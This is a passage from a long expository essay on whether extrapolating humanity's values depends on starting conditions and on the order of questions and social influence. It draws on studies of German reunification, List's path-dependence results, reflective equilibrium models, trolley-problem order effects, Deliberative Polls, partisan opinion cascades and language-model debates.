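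The results were less encouraging when societies set their own penalties, with only one society in six escaping blue. People who still preferred blue chose high penalties for leaving it, and people who preferred green then raised those penalties too, to avoid the costs of a messy transition. This suggests that a group able to rewrite the rules of its own extrapolation, as Yudkowsky wanted, might use that power to stay where it is, even when nearly everyone would prefer to move.

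The experimenters set each student's preferences by paying for colors, so those preferences couldn't adapt to the prevailing norm. The experiment is good evidence that behavior can get stuck, but it can't show whether people come to value the equilibrium they live in.

### East and West Germans

To learn whether a social order has a lasting effect on values, researchers need one that existed long enough to shape people and then ended. Divided Germany comes close. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist regime that controlled much of the economy, while West Germans lived in a market economy.

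In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys taken after reunification that asked whether the state, private forces or a mixture of both should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favored the state more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under Communism longer. In the 2005 working paper version, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, the difference remained after controlling for economic incentives, so East Germans favored the state not only because they needed the benefits more. The two groups' views were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

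A later follow-up added answers from 2017, and the forecast now looks optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that the state should be responsible. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the group needing help. Between 2002 and 2017, it narrowed significantly further on only one of the five questions, support for the unemployed. The gap on support for the sick shrank by only 1.5 points, to 9.8 points, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to close.

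The follow-up also found that after 2002, individuals on average showed no further significant convergence, and most of the remaining convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. But even among Germans born after reunification, those with Eastern parents were more likely to favor the state than those with Western parents, regardless of where they themselves lived.

Stuck behavior is a poor explanation for this. By 2017, the Communist government had been gone for 27 years, so nobody had to fear it when answering a survey, and some people with the more Eastern views had never lived under it. Decades of living under that government seem to have changed what people wanted from the state, and families passed some of that change on.

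One objection is that the regions already differed before the division, and that many people left the East before the border closed in 1961. If supporters of free markets were more likely to leave, some of the gap would reflect who stayed. But that would not easily explain why people who had lived under Communism longer supported the state more strongly, or why individuals' views moved closer together between 1997 and 2002. Current conditions also explain part of the gap. Unemployment was higher in the East, and allowing for it reduces the estimated 1997 gap by roughly a quarter to a third.

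It is harder to say how much of the difference would survive extrapolation. Some of it may reflect factual mistakes, such as about whether private insurers can be trusted to pay, which better information could correct. The people in the survey had not reflected under anything like ideal conditions, but they had spent 27 years in one country with the same national politics, which is about the closest historical case to people having "grown up farther together". The gap narrowed quickly and then almost stalled, much like the earlier example in which reflection removes a smaller fraction of the gap each round and never closes it. Three survey years are too few to tell whether this gap will close.

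A designer also cannot treat the West German view as unaffected by its starting point. West Germans grew up in an economic system that could shape what they wanted, and they too became more favorable to the state between 1997 and 2017. If the two groups' views eventually meet, where they meet may depend partly on both histories and on the larger size of the Western population.

### A change that faded

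Some influences leave no lasting mark on values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help with the reasoning without recommending a choice or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

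Compared with people who only read, those who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and most of it came from the conversation group valuing self-enhancement more. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

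The effect largely disappeared once the influence ended, which is the opposite of hysteresis. This may be partly because nothing else in the participants' lives had changed. Paying 29 fathers fails for a similar reason, because too few others have moved for the change to last. But the conversations were also far shorter than four decades of Communism, so comparing the two can't show whether duration or social support matters more. The effects of brief influences sometimes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that still affected people's values four weeks later, and five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to persuade, which shifted moral judgments for two weeks.

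If an extrapolation stops straight after a simulated discussion, it may record a shift in people's values that would have disappeared by the next topic. Waiting would filter out such shifts, but not differences like the German one, which it has so far only reduced.

### Habits that carry over from earlier institutions

A starting equilibrium can also affect matters it did not involve. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) models a society that adopts institutions (sets of rules that give people incentives) one after another. When a new institution arrives, some people begin by doing what they already do in similar ones. Everyone then learns from experience until behavior settles into an equilibrium. If several equilibria are possible, the old habits can determine which one is reached.

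Suppose a village sets up a market where cheating is easy and only wariness works, a loan cooperative that can run on either trust or wariness, and a harvest team in which only trust works. If the market comes first and the cooperative second, people bring their wariness into the cooperative and stay wary there, even after they learn to trust one another on the harvest team. If the harvest team comes first and the cooperative second, the cooperative runs on trust. The village has the same three institutions either way, but people behave differently in the cooperative. Bednar and Page show that any set of institutions is open to this kind of path dependence unless each of them has only one equilibrium.

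In 1894, Horace Plunkett encouraged the Irish to copy Germany's rural credit cooperatives. The Irish versions failed, partly because members would not force their neighbors to repay. In 1970, Italy gave its regions identical governments, and those in the north outperformed those in the south. The political scientist Robert Putnam traced the difference to habits of trust and suspicion that were a thousand years old. These real cases show how habits could carry over, but they do not test the model, and a habit of trusting people is not the same as valuing trust.

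Two of the model's results suggest that a designer could weaken the influence of the starting point by avoiding strong punishments and encouraging varied behavior. Strong punishments can stop people from trying to break an established pattern, which fits the experiment in which high penalties kept everyone on blue. On variety, *Choosing a future based on the past* (Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page, 2015) used an earlier model and found less path dependence when institutions led people to behave in different ways than when everyone converged on the same strategy.

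Another result shows how a test of an extrapolation can mislead. As people rely more on old habits, the order of later institutions matters less, because the first one has a much stronger influence. If the villagers were so set in their ways that they carried the market's wariness even into the harvest team, they would be wary in every later institution, whatever the order. A designer who kept the same starting point and shuffled the later steps would get the same answer every time, and could wrongly conclude that history did not matter, when the starting point had determined the answer.

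## Whether the order of questions and experiences changes the result

A person's answer to one question can affect their answer to the next, much as habits carried over between institutions in Bednar and Page's village. Someone may choose a second answer that fits the first, and might have answered both questions differently in the reverse order, even with the same evidence and initial inclinations.

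### When earlier decisions bind later ones

List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, worked out exactly when order matters for someone whose earlier decisions constrain later ones. The person starts with an inclination to accept or not accept each proposition on its own, then considers the propositions one at a time. The person follows that inclination unless the propositions already accepted logically settle the next one, in which case the person follows the logic. The accepted propositions therefore never contradict one another.

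Suppose Maya is inclined to accept three propositions: animal suffering matters greatly; if animal suffering matters greatly, factory farming is wrong; and factory farming is not wrong. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so whichever two she accepts first, she must then reject the third.

| Maya accepts first | She must then conclude |
|---|---|
| Animal suffering matters greatly, and if it does, factory farming is wrong | Factory farming is wrong |
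| Animal suffering matters greatly, and factory farming is not wrong | The suffering does not make factory farming wrong |
| If animal suffering matters greatly, factory farming is wrong, and factory farming is not wrong | Animal suffering does not matter greatly |

Maya reasons validly every time, and her inclinations never change. Only the order differs.

List calls path dependence strong when one order leads to accepting a proposition and another leads to accepting its negation. This happens if and only if one consistent set of propositions that the person is inclined to accept implies the proposition and another implies its negation. Maya's inclinations meet this condition because her first two propositions imply that factory farming is wrong, and her third is that it isn't.

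Maya might not notice the inconsistency, because she is not inclined to accept any proposition together with its negation. List shows that if someone is inclined to accept exactly one of each such pair, a hidden inconsistency like hers always comes with a failure of deductive closure. This means the person doesn't accept everything that follows from the other things they accept, just as Maya accepts two premises but not their conclusion.

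Path dependence is weak when two orders merely give different results. Suppose Noor is inclined to accept Maya's first two propositions and has no inclination about factory farming. If Noor considers factory farming last, Noor must conclude from the other two propositions that it is wrong. If Noor considers it first, Noor reaches no verdict, and the procedure never returns to the question. When a person's inclinations are consistent, this weaker kind of path dependence occurs if and only if deductive closure fails. It is fairly harmless, because asking Noor again at the end would remove it.

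A person whose inclinations are consistent and deductively closed will reach the same conclusions regardless of order. But this guarantee leaves out people whose inclinations conflict, and they most need to reflect, since much of the purpose of reflection is to reconcile such conflicts.

However, the result means that order can change only the verdicts that a conflict or a gap affects. If Maya is also inclined to think that torture is wrong, and this inclination has no logical connection to her views about animals, she will think so in every order. A designer could also save work by looking for inconsistencies among a person's inclinations instead of trying every order.

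### Groups and agendas

A majority's views can be inconsistent even when every member's views are consistent. In a 2002 draft of the paper, List gives the example of a three-member government voting on whether to increase three kinds of spending and whether to raise taxes. The members all agree that increasing all three kinds would require higher taxes.

| | Education | Health care | Defense | Higher taxes |
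|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the voters decide on taxes first, they reject the increase. They then approve more money for education and health care, but have to reject more money for defense, although a majority supports it. If they decide on taxes last, they approve more money for all three and have to raise taxes, which they all oppose.

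A better voting rule cannot guarantee that a group will reach the same conclusions in every order. List considers rules that settle each proposition from the votes on that proposition, count everyone equally, and allow members to hold any complete and logically coherent set of views. Any such rule that always gives a verdict on every proposition will lead some groups to opposite conclusions in different orders. Order will not affect the conclusions of many other groups, because their members' views happen to combine consistently.

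This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Without having to change anyone's mind, someone who wants more defense spending can ask to consider taxes last, and someone who opposes it can ask to consider them first.

Fixing the order in advance stops this kind of manipulation, but members can still gain by voting insincerely. Suppose the vote on taxes comes first and Member 3 cares most about defense. Member 3 supports health care but can defeat it by voting against it, which leaves room for defense. List shows that if every order would give the same result, and extra votes for a proposition never hurt it, no single member can gain by misstating their views. So even if a designer only ever uses one order, the people in a simulated assembly may have a reason to be insincere when other orders would give different results.

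List discusses three escape routes, each of which gives up one of his conditions. The first is to stop insisting on a verdict for every question. If the group accepts only what everyone accepts, order makes no difference, but any member can block a verdict. A large majority can be enough to prevent contradictory results. With m separate questions on the agenda, the group must require support from a share of more than

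(m − 1) / m

of its members. That is more than 80 percent for five questions and more than 99 percent for 100. Even then, order can affect which questions get a verdict. Extrapolating humanity's values would involve far more than 100 connected questions, so this guarantee would require near-unanimity.

The second route is to let one consistent person decide everything, which would defeat the purpose of extrapolating a group.

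The third relies on the members being able to stand in one line, perhaps from most liberal to most conservative, so that on every question all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its views are as consistent as that person's. The people at the two ends can still disagree about everything. A designer could produce this pattern of views by forbidding some combinations, which List calls the coercive solution, or could hope that discussion produces it.

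Sometimes the subject suggests an order, such as taking basic questions before the ones that depend on them. But people disagree about which questions are basic. One person might have Maya start with the general claim about animal suffering, and another with her judgment about factory farming, because she finds it more obvious.

### Letting people change their minds

One could reply that ideal reflection would not bind people to their early decisions. List thought the rule best suited to situations such as when courts follow precedent, when governments would lose credibility by reversing themselves, or when decisions are too difficult or expensive to undo. A simulated person with unlimited time has none of these reasons to stick to a decision, so Maya could reconsider.

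She would still need a rule for deciding what to give up. Suppose she always accepts the proposition in front of her and drops the oldest one that conflicts with it. She accepts the claim about suffering and then the conditional, and when she accepts that factory farming is not wrong, she drops the claim about suffering. When she reconsiders that claim, she accepts it again and drops the conditional. When she reconsiders the conditional, she drops her view that factory farming is not wrong. She can repeat this cycle forever, so her conclusion depends on when she stops. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the same worry about people in general, whose moral judgments might never settle as they keep returning to old arguments.

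A better rule would be to give up the belief she is least sure of. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that animal suffering matters greatly, 80 percent sure of the conditional and 60 percent sure that factory farming is not wrong. She will then give up the belief that factory farming is not wrong, whatever the order. This solves the problem if there are no ties and the order doesn't affect how sure she is.

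Models of reflective equilibrium use a more elaborate version of this idea. In Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. The model scores each combination of the two by

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness,

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments, systematicity how much the theory implies from few principles, and faithfulness how much of the original commitments the person has kept. The person first picks the theory that scores best given the commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and so on until nothing changes. The process always stops. Because the person considers all the sentences together, there is no first or last case, and no early decision is final.

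In one example, a topic has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies that 3, 4 and 5 are true and 6 is false. Sentence 2 implies that 5, 6 and 7 are true and 4 is false. A person who begins by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can systematize most of them with sentence 1 or sentence 2, but not both. The two results score equally well, and a random choice decides which one the person reaches. If the person begins by rejecting sentence 6 instead of accepting it, sentence 1 scores better and the person adopts it.

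Beisbart and colleagues ran simulations on this topic from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and the simulated person reached the best available score in 95 percent of runs. When they varied the weights instead, using the four starting points from their examples, the figure was 88 percent. So step-by-step revision usually reaches a very good result, but different people may reach different ones, because which result is best depends on where each person started.

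Later simulations with the same model tested how often different starting points lead to the same result. They used 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Just over half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, in which the score is the best available and the theory implies exactly what the person is committed to. Of these, 77 percent led to only one such equilibrium, however ties were broken. The other 23 percent led to more than one, so the same person could end up with different views by chance.

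Two people usually ended up with different views. In 2,444 topics, each person's starting views led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two reached the same one in only 27 percent of those topics. Reflection did bring people closer, since someone could consistently hold both sets of views in only 7 percent of the pairs of starting views but 31 percent of the pairs of final views.

A further test covered all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 topics. In a typical topic, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. Yet in all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted from at least one starting point and rejected from at least one other, so the robust core would be empty if every starting point were admissible. But many of the starting points were combinations of views that nobody would hold, and a designer who begins from people's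 actual views has far fewer to consider.

The results also depend on the model's settings. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model and found that their behavior depended so heavily on factors such as the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about performance. The weights are free parameters of the kind Forethought described. Reflection cannot determine them because the model needs them to start.

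Considering everything together also quickly becomes impossible. A topic with 100 sentences has more than 10^47 possible sets of commitments, so no computer could compare them all. A procedure for real moral questions would have to examine a few sentences at a time, in some order.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled this kind of piecemeal reflection. In their model, each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN, and a person's principle is to approve every case that is close enough to a central one. Suppose that Ann and Bob both approve cases that differ from YYYN in at most one feature. They then meet the case NYYY, which differs in two, and both feel that they should approve it. Ann moves the center of her principle to NYYN and Bob moves his to YYYY. Both changes let them approve NYYY, and no smaller change would. But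 when they meet NNYN, Ann's principle leads her to approve it and Bob's leads him to reject it.

In this model, as in List's, verdicts are final, and later changes must be consistent with them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to make it easier for each person to reach an equilibrium, and every simulated person did. The members of a group of ten still tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared a starting principle, intuitions or a way of handling conflicts. Allowing people to reopen old cases might bring them closer together, but it might also keep some from ever reaching an equilibrium.

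### Order effects in moral judgment

If Maya gives up whatever she is least sure of, the order of her questions matters only when it affects how sure she is. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether order affects people's moral judgments by giving them the same cases in different orders.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups, using cases that included versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. People were more likely to judge the two actions morally equivalent if they saw the footbridge case first. Order affected judgments of the switch case more than those of the footbridge case.

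This looks like a milder version of List's rule. Someone who first forms a firm view about pushing a person off a bridge may carry it over to the switch case, while someone who starts with the switch has a weaker view to carry over. The effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed such effects in experts.

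Order also affected participants' views of general principles. After the cases, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Philosophers' answers depended on the order in which they had seen the cases. The same was true of a principle about moral luck, which concerns whether, for example, a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. This matters more for extrapolation than a shift on a single case, because people use principles to decide many later cases. However, order did not affect philosophers' views of a third principle, about harmful acts and omissions, while among non-philosophers it affected only that one.

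The participants might have answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to variations of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Trolley problems are so well known that philosophers who saw one could often guess what was coming next.

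Order effects were no smaller among philosophers, people who had been asked to reflect, or people who said they had expertise on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the study. The same was true of framing effects, which come from wording alone. In one case, a disease threatens 800 people. One program will save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the first program when the options are described in terms of how many will be saved, and the second when they are described in terms of how many will die, although the numbers are the same.

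An extrapolation could simulate reflection lasting far longer than fifteen seconds, so these results can't show that order effects would persist after such reflection. They are evidence, though, that training and familiarity aren't enough to remove these effects.

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have argued that some order effects may be rational updating, because considering one case can teach you something relevant to the next. If the footbridge case makes you notice that it matters whether you use someone as a means, you have a reason to look at the switch case differently. Someone who sees the switch case first judges it without that insight. The two people give different answers because they have considered different things so far, and neither has made a mistake.

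If this reply is right, learning the same things in a different order should make no difference in the end, so people should agree once they have seen both cases and had a chance to reconsider. The questions about principles come close to testing this, because everyone had seen the same cases before answering them. Philosophers' answers still differed by order, which suggests that updating does not explain all of their order effects. A better test would ask people to judge all the cases again at the end, and an extrapolation procedure could do the same.

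### Two issues in New Haven

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in a Deliberative Poll held over a weekend in Connecticut in March 2002. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts, then answers the same survey again. This one covered whether to expand New Haven's airport and whether towns in the region should share tax revenue from new businesses.

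The 133 people who attended formed 16 small groups. The researchers randomly assigned eight groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight to do the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues. Participants answered the survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end. The table gives each group's average on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean stronger support for the first option over the second.

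| Question | Issue discussed first | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand or end airport service | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Non-mandatory sharing or local control | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| | Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Non-mandatory or mandatory sharing | Airport | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| | Revenue sharing | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

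The clearest pattern is on revenue sharing versus local control. After the first session, the people who had discussed revenue sharing had moved well toward it, while the others had hardly moved. By the end, the others had caught up. In each half of the sample, the option that would have beaten every other in head-to-head majority votes changed from state-encouraged sharing to voluntary sharing, but only during the period when that half discussed the issue. If the poll had stopped at lunchtime on Saturday, the two halves would have recommended different policies, but by the end they recommended the same one.

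The updating account predicts this, but some differences remained. The largest was on the airport, where those who discussed it first ended up 0.19 lower than the others. They had started 0.08 lower, so order could explain only about 0.11 of the gap. Farrar and colleagues did not test the final gaps directly, but their standard errors for each group's change imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for the difference in change between the two orders on the airport. Chance could easily have produced that difference, and the same is true of both questions about revenue sharing.

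With so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a large effect. The airport figures are compatible with an order effect of up to about 0.3, three times the average change in the whole sample. The joint session on Sunday may have removed differences that would otherwise have lasted, and people from different groups could talk over meals. The researchers designed the experiment to test whether the formal discussions were what changed people's views, and they varied the order mainly for that purpose.

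The choice of issues also matters. Any view about the airport is compatible with any view about revenue sharing, so a decision about one does little to constrain the other. In List's model, order matters because propositions conflict. A closer test would give different groups the same arguments about a single issue in different orders, or ask them to settle connected questions such as Maya's.

The experiment offers some support for List's third escape route. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings of the options fit a single line, with each person liking an option less the further it was from their favorite. For revenue sharing, this share rose from 52 to 80 percent over the weekend. For the airport, which local newspapers had covered much more, it rose only from 77 to 81 percent. These results concern rankings, whereas List's condition concerns yes-or-no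 judgments, but they suggest that discussion can organize disagreement without removing it.

### How long the effects of deliberation last

All these measurements came immediately after the discussion. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed people for more than a year after "America in One Room", a national Deliberative Poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered much the same surveys without attending.

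Participants discussed 47 proposals, 26 of which had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions had moved closer together on 20 of these 26. Ten months later, participants' views had moved much of the way back, and the effect on policy views seemed to have disappeared when participants were compared with the control group.

Just before the 2020 election, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the difference lasted because the weekend increased participants' political engagement.

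They do not see the fading of policy views as a failure. A Deliberative Poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterward people forget details and return to their usual news and friends. An extrapolation that stopped right after a discussion would record temporary views, as it would after the brief AI conversations. But one that waited for those views to fade might record the influence of people's ordinary lives instead of what they had learned.

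Everyone in Dallas discussed the same five topics, so the study did not test order. But it suggests how an early experience could matter after its direct effects are gone. People who become more engaged in politics may follow the news more closely and talk about it more, and so hear arguments they would otherwise have missed.

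## Whether the order in which people influence one another changes the result

Suppose Ann holds a new view and Bob an old one, and each adopts the other's view on reflection. If Ann reflects first, she adopts the old view. Bob then finds that Ann agrees with him, so both end with the old view. If Bob reflects first, both end with the new view. If they keep reflecting at the same time, they swap views forever.

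The people and their starting views are the same in all three cases, so the schedule alone decides the result. If a procedure picked at random who reflects next, each view would have a 50 percent chance of winning. Few people defer to others this completely, but anyone who simulates a group needs to know when the schedule can change the result.

### When order makes no difference

Suppose nobody supports a reform at first, and each person has a fixed rule for when to support it. Suppose also that extra supporters can make someone more willing to support the reform but never less, and that everyone keeps getting turns to reconsider. Then the same people will end up supporting the reform whatever order the turns come in.

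Nobody who joins ever leaves. People join when the current supporters are enough for them, and they would leave only if the group had since lost a supporter. Nobody could be the first to leave for that reason, because no supporter would have been lost yet. So the group grows until nobody else wants to join.

Suppose some people end up supporting the reform in sequence X but never do in sequence Y, and let Dana be the first of them to join in X. Everyone who already supported the reform when Dana joined in X also ends up supporting it in Y. On her next turn in Y after they have all joined, Dana sees at least the supporters who were enough for her in X, so she joins, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument holds with X and Y swapped, so both sequences end with the same supporters.

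Order can still affect how long people take to reach their final views. Suppose Ann supports the reform unprompted, Bob supports it once one other person does, and Cara once two others do. If they take turns in that order, all three support it after one round. In the reverse order, only Ann joins in the first round, Bob joins in the second and Cara in the third. A designer who stopped after one round could mistake this difference in speed for a difference in final views.

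The same argument applies in reverse if everyone starts as a supporter, because people can then only stop supporting the norm. A group can therefore show hysteresis without an order effect. The town of 100 fathers ends with 10 supporters if nobody supports the norm at first and with 80 if everyone does, regardless of the order in which the fathers influence one another.

In the opening example, support does encourage support, since Ann and Bob each follow the other, but they start with different views. If both had held the old view, no schedule would have changed it. Order can also matter when support discourages support. Suppose a street has no neighborhood watch, and Ann and Bob will each run one only if the other doesn't. Whoever decides first will run it. If they always decide at the same time, both volunteer, then both withdraw, and they keep alternating.

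If support only ever encourages more support, a designer can compare two runs, one in which nobody supports the reform at first and one in which everybody does. Real groups start with a mixture of views, which lies between these extremes and stays between them if people take turns in the same order. So if both runs end with the same supporters, neither the starting point nor the order affects the result. This test is unreliable when some people react against others, or when chance affects how they respond.

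### Parties that swap sides

Political opinion can break the condition, because one party's support for a policy may make the other party less likely to support it. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether the people who happen to answer first can determine which party takes which side. They randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" of equal size and asked them whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, and each answer updated the display for the next person. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

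Among people who identified strongly with a party, influence widened the average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed from about 10 percentage points to 29. But on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds might have missed this and concluded that the parties had deep ideological differences. For example, Democrats favored a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, and the sides were reversed in two others. In 49 percent of comparisons between two influence worlds, the party more likely to agree was different, which is about what chance would produce.

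The first ten people to answer were a good guide to what followed. Macy and colleagues measured alignment as the share of Democrats who agreed minus the share of Republicans who did. Alignment among the first ten had a correlation of 0.67 with alignment among everyone who answered later. Alignment in the worlds without influence, which reflects what people thought on their own, had a correlation of only 0.18 with alignment in the influence worlds. (Later in the paper this second figure is 0.43, which would still make the first ten people the better guide.)

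Unrelated opinions also became linked, in different ways in different worlds. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, while in another they were more likely to think so. An extrapolation run once on such a population might report one of these accidental combinations of opinions as the population's considered ideology.

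Each world contained different people, so the experiment did not test order alone. But people were assigned to worlds at random, and random splits of those who had answered without influence produced far fewer reversals. The differences between the influence worlds therefore probably came mostly from who happened to answer early.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before giving their own opinion, they had to choose an explanation for their party's position and make their prediction. This reversed the ranking of the two guides.

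| Correlation with alignment in the influence worlds | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the first ten people | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Alignment in the worlds without influence | 0.18 (or 0.43) | 0.69 |

Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but 38 percent of the predictions in the influence worlds went against the displayed trend. They suggest that choosing an explanation drew people's attention to the statement itself. If so, a brief prompt to think about reasons was enough to make people's predictions depend more on the issue and less on the early answers, which is encouraging for extrapolation. But the second experiment changed several things at once, and outcomes still varied unpredictably between worlds.

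Both experiments made reversals easy to produce. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which people had little existing opinion, and they accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on issues such as reproductive rights. They also showed the statements in the leading party's color and asked people to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Participants could not revise their answers after seeing how opinion developed. They also did not discuss the statements, though it is unclear whether discussion would have made reversals less likely, since Macy and colleagues thought a chat room would have made social influence much stronger.

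### Songs, and whether early accidents fade

The design came from an earlier experiment called Music Lab. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others entered one of eight worlds, where they could also see how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

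The download counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity than when it arranged them at random in a grid. Still, the best songs, judged by their popularity among people who chose independently, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A robust core drawn from the eight worlds might therefore include the judgment that a very good song is better than a very bad one, but would leave most songs in the middle unranked.

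These differences may also have been temporary. Macy and colleagues report a reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt, who found that the influence worlds were converging toward the results without influence. They attribute this to small corrections that built up through the download counts. Whenever someone downloaded an unpopular song, its count rose, so the next person was more likely to try it.

Macy and colleagues designed their display to show only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of 30. Someone who broke with their party would usually leave the display unchanged, so the next person would see no sign of it. They argue that this is realistic because people more often know which party backs a policy than by how much. They found no convergence between the first, middle and last thirds of participants, but could not rule it out in a longer experiment.

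Whether an early accident fades can depend on whether the designer tells simulated people how many others agree or only which side is ahead. But showing exact numbers doesn't guarantee that the accident will fade. *Leading the Herd astray* describes an experiment in which researchers inverted the true popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is closer to hysteresis, since the false figures created a new starting point.

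### Exchanging reasons

People can copy a popular choice without knowing why others made it. In a discussion, they can ask for reasons and reject bad ones, which might weaken the influence of whoever spoke first. But they may also agree with others to be liked.

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues try to separate the effect of weighing arguments from the effects of seeking approval and avoiding disagreement. They compare people's attitudes with their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and thought, which are close to what extrapolation is meant to find. Weighing arguments should move people toward these attitudes. Seeking approval and avoiding disagreement should instead make group members' attitudes more alike (homogenization), push the group's average toward the nearer extreme (polarization), and pull it toward the views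 of socially advantaged members (domination).

Luskin and colleagues looked for these patterns in 21 Deliberative Polls, in which 372 small groups discussed a total of 139 issues. This gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Pattern | Share of cases | Average change on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | Average moved 0.022 toward the middle |
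| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | Average moved at most 0.015, in either direction |

The ranges for domination cover gender, education, income and all three together. The average participant moved by about 0.2, but the numbers are small because people moved in different directions, as you would expect if they were responding to arguments more than to pressure.

Organizers of Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random and keep their survey answers anonymous. They don't ask groups to reach agreement, and they discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. Luskin and colleagues expect more homogenization and polarization when a design lacks these features. If CEV asked simulated people to reach agreement, it could produce the coherence it was meant to detect.

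The study is only indirect evidence about order because the researchers did not compare speaking orders. A whole group could also follow its first speaker in the same direction without its members becoming more alike. The New Haven poll varied the order of issues, not of speakers.

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) varied the speaking order in debates among language models rather than people. One stronger model and two copies of a weaker one debated multiple-choice questions, mainly in science and mathematics. They took turns giving reasons for four rounds, and the majority's final answer became the group's answer. For each of ten combinations of models, the researchers changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the other two.

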